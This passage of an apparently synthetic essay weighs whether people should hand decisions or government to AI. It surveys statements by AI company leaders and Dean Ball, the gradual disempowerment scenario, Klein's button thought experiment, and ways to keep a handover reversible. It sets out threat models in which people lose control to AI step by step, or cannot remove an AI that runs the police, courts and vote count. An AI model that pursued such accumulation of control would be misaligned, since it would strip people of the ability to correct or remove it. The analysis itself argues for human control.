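| The economy | 2024 | In one possible future, AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people |
| Government | November 2026 | "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea" |

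He made the last statement on 25 November, the day Axios published Mills's article. Her unnamed sources said that many people at Anthropic think superintelligent AI should make some decisions in humanity's place. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority. The article also cited an Anthropic slide from several years ago, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". None of this establishes what Amodei believes.

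An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often publicly advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The reported reply didn't address what employees believe. That training also wouldn't prevent a handover, because an AI that accepts authority people freely give it isn't undermining their oversight.

Amodei called the claim that he wants people to surrender their free will "absurd". He wrote that supporters of autocracy have said for thousands of years that it produces better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks people should refuse autocracy even if it is true. He thinks the same argument applies to government by AI. He treats automating particular tasks as a separate matter. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) quotes his view that letting AI drive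 cars or design cancer drugs "will save a lot of lives".

Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?* reports that Dario Amodei thinks companies may need to slow some deployments so that workers can adapt, and that people should be free to do some things themselves even where AI is more efficient. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he wants governments, society, companies and individuals to share decisions about how much autonomy AI should have.

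Amodei's February remark about life-critical decisions is consistent with this, since choosing a treatment is a task, not a form of government. His 2024 remark about the economy is harder to reconcile with it, because governments spend much of their time deciding who gets what. He presented it as one possibility and added that the AI's choices could derive from human values. But the example shows that it may be hard to distinguish a task from governing.

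Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues, more basically, that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such powerful AI at all. It also quotes a February interview in which Amodei said representative governments might one day have input into the constitution that sets out Claude's values, but that he wouldn't give them input now because legislatures are so slow. That is in tension with his view that people should never give up legitimacy for efficiency, although he was talking about delaying their input.

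### Leaders who reject a handover

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI called a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. He also said that the need to keep people in control should "ultimately constrain AI progress", as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports.

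OpenAI made this its official position on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*. If building superintelligence meant that people lost control, the company would choose not to build it at all. It wants a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond people's control. If such an AI redesigned a country's electricity grid in a way no engineer could follow, engineers could still switch the AI off, but they could not judge whether they should. OpenAI says the limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. It currently favours setting shared thresholds for AI's capability using perplexity, the text-prediction score that Pachocki proposed, combined with other evaluations.

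Amodei accuses unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. OpenAI's planned automated AI researcher would certainly leave people with less to do in at least one field. The accusation is a reason to judge the companies by what they decline to build or sell, though it doesn't make the argument for human control wrong.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has made the fullest case against a handover. In *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture at Harvard and presented as his own view, he imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong incentive to stop managing. If this happens everywhere, competition will cause people to lose control of the economy, whether or not anyone wanted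 that. People might still do well if the machines cared about them, or they might become steadily less relevant. Ball's "silent consensus" is the rarely stated assumption that human primacy will end in some way like this. He told Mills that the view is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that not everyone who holds it thinks the outcome would be good.

The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees with Ball that people should stay in charge, but criticises him for never explaining why human control is valuable. In his lecture, Ball appealed to humanity's history of building civilisation and called his attitude "human chauvinism". The article would base the case for human control on people's freedom to choose and their capacity to choose well. It also says that Ball would restrict knowledge of AI to a trusted few, perhaps through nationalisation, and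 that this could replace rule by AI with rule by a monopoly.

The first complaint is a good one, since building something doesn't by itself give people a right to run it forever. The second is harder to reconcile with Ball's August statement that no company or small group of companies should control the economy. But he also wants collective action against a few serious dangers, and any institution strong enough to take that action could abuse its power.

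### Three reasons to keep a decision

People can want to keep a decision for different reasons:

- **To correct errors.** Someone has to be able to notice a mistake and put it right. This reason gets weaker as the AI becomes better than the people who would correct it.
- **To protect people whose interests may later be ignored.** An AI that serves everyone today might serve only its owner after an update or a change of government. This reason remains however accurate the AI is.
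- **To govern themselves.** People may value making their own decisions even when someone else would decide better.

In *AI #191*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that an AI would apply the law more accurately than a typical jury, but says that juries exist to prevent abuses and protect people's rights. He would keep human jurors and let them ask an AI questions. They could reject its answer, but would have to do so deliberately. He also quotes Robin Hanson's warning that powerful people may press AI firms to slant their systems.

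### A diagnosis, an air strike and a budget

Doctors can test whether overruling a diagnostic AI corrects more errors than it causes. Suppose that in 1,000 diagnoses the AI alone makes 20 mistakes and doctors alone make 50. If doctors overrule the AI 40 times, correcting 10 of its mistakes but replacing 30 right answers with wrong ones, the total is 40 mistakes, which is fewer than doctors make alone but twice as many as the AI makes alone. If they overrule it only 12 times, correcting 10 mistakes and adding two, the total falls to 12. A hospital could measure this by following up its patients, and let doctors overrule the AI only in the kinds of case where doing so improves the results.

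Patients would also need protection from an insurer that wanted the AI to miss expensive illnesses, but independent doctors could look for this by checking a sample of cases. Self-government matters a great deal in choosing a treatment but less in diagnosis, because whether someone has cancer is a question of fact. A patient who would rather have a few good months than a year of painful treatment has not made a mistake. So people have good reason to hand over many diagnoses to the AI while leaving the choice of treatment to patients.

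Military decisions vary more. If a missile will arrive in two minutes and an officer needs five to approve a response, requiring approval means having no defence. Autonomous lethal weapons go much further, since they identify, track and kill people with no human intervention. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, an interview with Mounk, Ball recounts that Anthropic's 2024 contract with the US Department of Defense restricted the use of such weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Officials later called the restrictions too onerous. When Anthropic refused to relax these two, the department dropped the company as a contractor and designated Claude a supply-chain risk.

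An air strike on the wrong building can't be undone, so the chance to correct an error has to come before the strike. It matters even more that soldiers can refuse to fire on their own country's citizens, because a ruler who had only obedient machines would not have to worry about refusal. These are strong reasons to keep people in charge of attacks on people, even if an AI would hit fewer wrong targets. The main difficulty is Amodei's argument about adversaries, since a country that required human approval for attacks might lose to one that didn't. The decision to go to war belongs to the public or its representatives, however well an AI could predict who would win.

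It is hard even to say what deciding better would mean for a national budget. An AI might show that a billion dollars would save more lives in hospitals than in care homes, but it couldn't show how much comfort in old age is worth compared with a longer life, because people disagree about that and no calculation can settle it. Errors may take years to appear, and people who lose out under an AI's budget can't vote the AI out.

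Many governments already let independent central banks set interest rates, partly because politicians might set them badly before an election. But legislators usually choose the bank's goals and can change them. An AI could similarly work out the effects of a budget or, as Amodei suggests, help citizens find common ground, while elected representatives decide what to spend. That might produce a worse budget than the AI would write alone. People who value self-government for itself have to accept some loss like this, and they should be willing to say how much. Few would accept 10,000 deaths a year so that doctors could go on making diagnoses, but many might accept slightly slower growth to keep control of taxes.

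### Klein's button

In a New York Times column of 18 October 2026, "Would You Press This Button?", Ezra Klein asks readers to imagine a big red button. If Americans press it, China will become so advanced that Americans can barely understand what is happening at the frontier of science and the economy. In return, they get new medicines, cheap energy and a long life of luxury in which they may not need to work, but they can never get back the control they give up. Klein compares this to giving up control to AI.

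According to *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026), Klein leans uneasily towards not pressing the button. He draws on the political theorist Francis Fukuyama to argue that people want recognition and struggle as well as prosperity, and concludes that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity". The journalist Kelsey Piper has a similar worry. In a passage quoted in *Humans Were Never in Control* (Hanania, 2026), she describes a future in which the economy grows a hundredfold or more but most people have little to look forward to.

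Fondacaro thinks Klein sees the problem from the top of society. Klein's father is a mathematician, and OpenAI's systems solved two central problems of his field in an afternoon. That is a real loss to people whose identity depends on working at the edge of knowledge, but most people already live in a world that others understand better. Fondacaro thinks the institutions and markets around AI matter more than its intelligence.

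This answers the complaint about inferiority well, since someone with a serious illness might gladly accept being worse at mathematics than a machine in return for a cure. But it doesn't address the permanent loss of control, which would leave people unable to correct a mistake or protect themselves if the medicines stopped coming. Many of those who would refuse to press the button might press it if they could reverse the choice after ten years. The treatment case involves no permanent surrender of control, so a person could consistently refuse Klein's button and accept the treatment.

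### Losing influence one sensible step at a time

Nobody is likely to build such a button. Klein thinks people are more likely to give up control through many small decisions that each seem sensible, a process known as gradual disempowerment. Jan Kulveit, who criticised Bostrom's paper on timing, set out the idea with colleagues in 2025. It could go like this:

1. Companies give more of their work to AI because it is cheaper or better. Those that refuse lose customers to those that don't.
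2. The same companies let AI take management decisions, because human managers are now the slowest part of the business.
3. Wages shrink as a share of the economy. Governments raise more of their money from data centres and less from people's pay.
4. Governments use AI to run their offices, police and armies, and need fewer people to cooperate with them.
5. Elections continue, but a government that ignores the result has less to fear from strikes, unpaid taxes or soldiers who refuse orders.

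The last three steps follow an argument in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026). Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to fight for them, staff their offices and pay taxes, and this has given people bargaining power. With enough AI, rulers could do without these people. Ball therefore thinks people could lose their power while still voting regularly. He borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rights that exist on paper with nothing to enforce them.

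Suppose taxes on wages supply 60% of a government's money. A general strike that stopped all wages would quickly force it to negotiate. If AI reduced that share to 5%, the government could probably wait for the strikers to give up.

This could happen even if no AI were misaligned and every acceptance passed the break-even test on its own. If each of 20 acceptances removed a tenth of people's remaining influence, they would end up with about 12% of the influence they started with. Someone who judged each offer separately would see only small losses. People would instead have to estimate the combined effect of all the offers they expect to accept, which is much harder than judging one treatment.

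### Reasons to doubt the gradual story

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades and that people and organisations will stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. It warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Demirer and colleagues' study of programmers gives this view some support. AI greatly increased the amount of code, but finished software grew much more slowly because people had to review it. But companies have an incentive to remove reviewers who slow them down, and Ball expects people to lose control in this way.

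Hanania's title, *Humans Were Never in Control*, states another objection. No individual controls the world economy, and most people have little influence over their government, but workers can strike together and voters can remove a president. Gradual disempowerment threatens this shared power, which people can lose even if none of them ever had much power individually.

People might also give up their jobs willingly if they received the profits. Fakti's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer* reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, described a society with no jobs in which everyone has a high income from automated production. He believes in this future, although he also warns that AI could destroy humanity. The income would solve poverty but wouldn't restore people's bargaining power, because whoever controlled the payments could reduce them, and people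 without jobs couldn't strike. They would be safer if they owned shares in the production themselves, as long as courts independent of the same AI enforced their ownership.

### Keeping a handover reversible

People can reverse a handover only if they have both the authority to take the decision back and the ability to make it themselves. A law can provide the authority. For example, parliament could let an AI draw up the budget for one year at a time, so that its role ends unless members vote to renew it. But if the finance ministry has dismissed everyone who could write a budget, members will have little choice but to renew the AI's role.

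Keeping that ability does some harm. In the example with a million patients, suppose that doctors stay in practice by choosing treatments for 5% of the patients, and that this leads to 500 extra deaths a year. Suppose also that if people had to withdraw the AI suddenly, 100,000 patients would die while unpractised doctors relearned the work, and that regular practice would prevent all those deaths. The practice then prevents more deaths than it causes, on average, if the chance of having to withdraw the AI is more than 1 in 200 each year. A hospital could reduce the number of extra deaths by giving doctors the cases in which they do almost as well as the AI.

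People also need to know whom to hold responsible. Ball proposes that when AI takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders' safety or property, others should be able to trace the action to a responsible person or an organisation under human control. An injured patient could then sue, and a regulator would know whose permission to withdraw.

Taking decisions back from an AI can become harder without anyone noticing. Before each renewal, a government could estimate how many people would be harmed if it switched the AI off for a month, and test the estimate by switching it off in one region where staff are ready to take over. If the estimate rose every year, the government would have a reason to train more people before letting the AI decide anything else.

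Some decisions can't be undone, however carefully people hand them over to an AI. People can replace an AI that writes a bad budget, but replacing one that starts a war won't bring back the dead. People should also avoid giving one AI control of both a service and the means of taking it back. If the AI that ran the hospitals also ran the police, the courts and the vote count, people would need its help to remove it.
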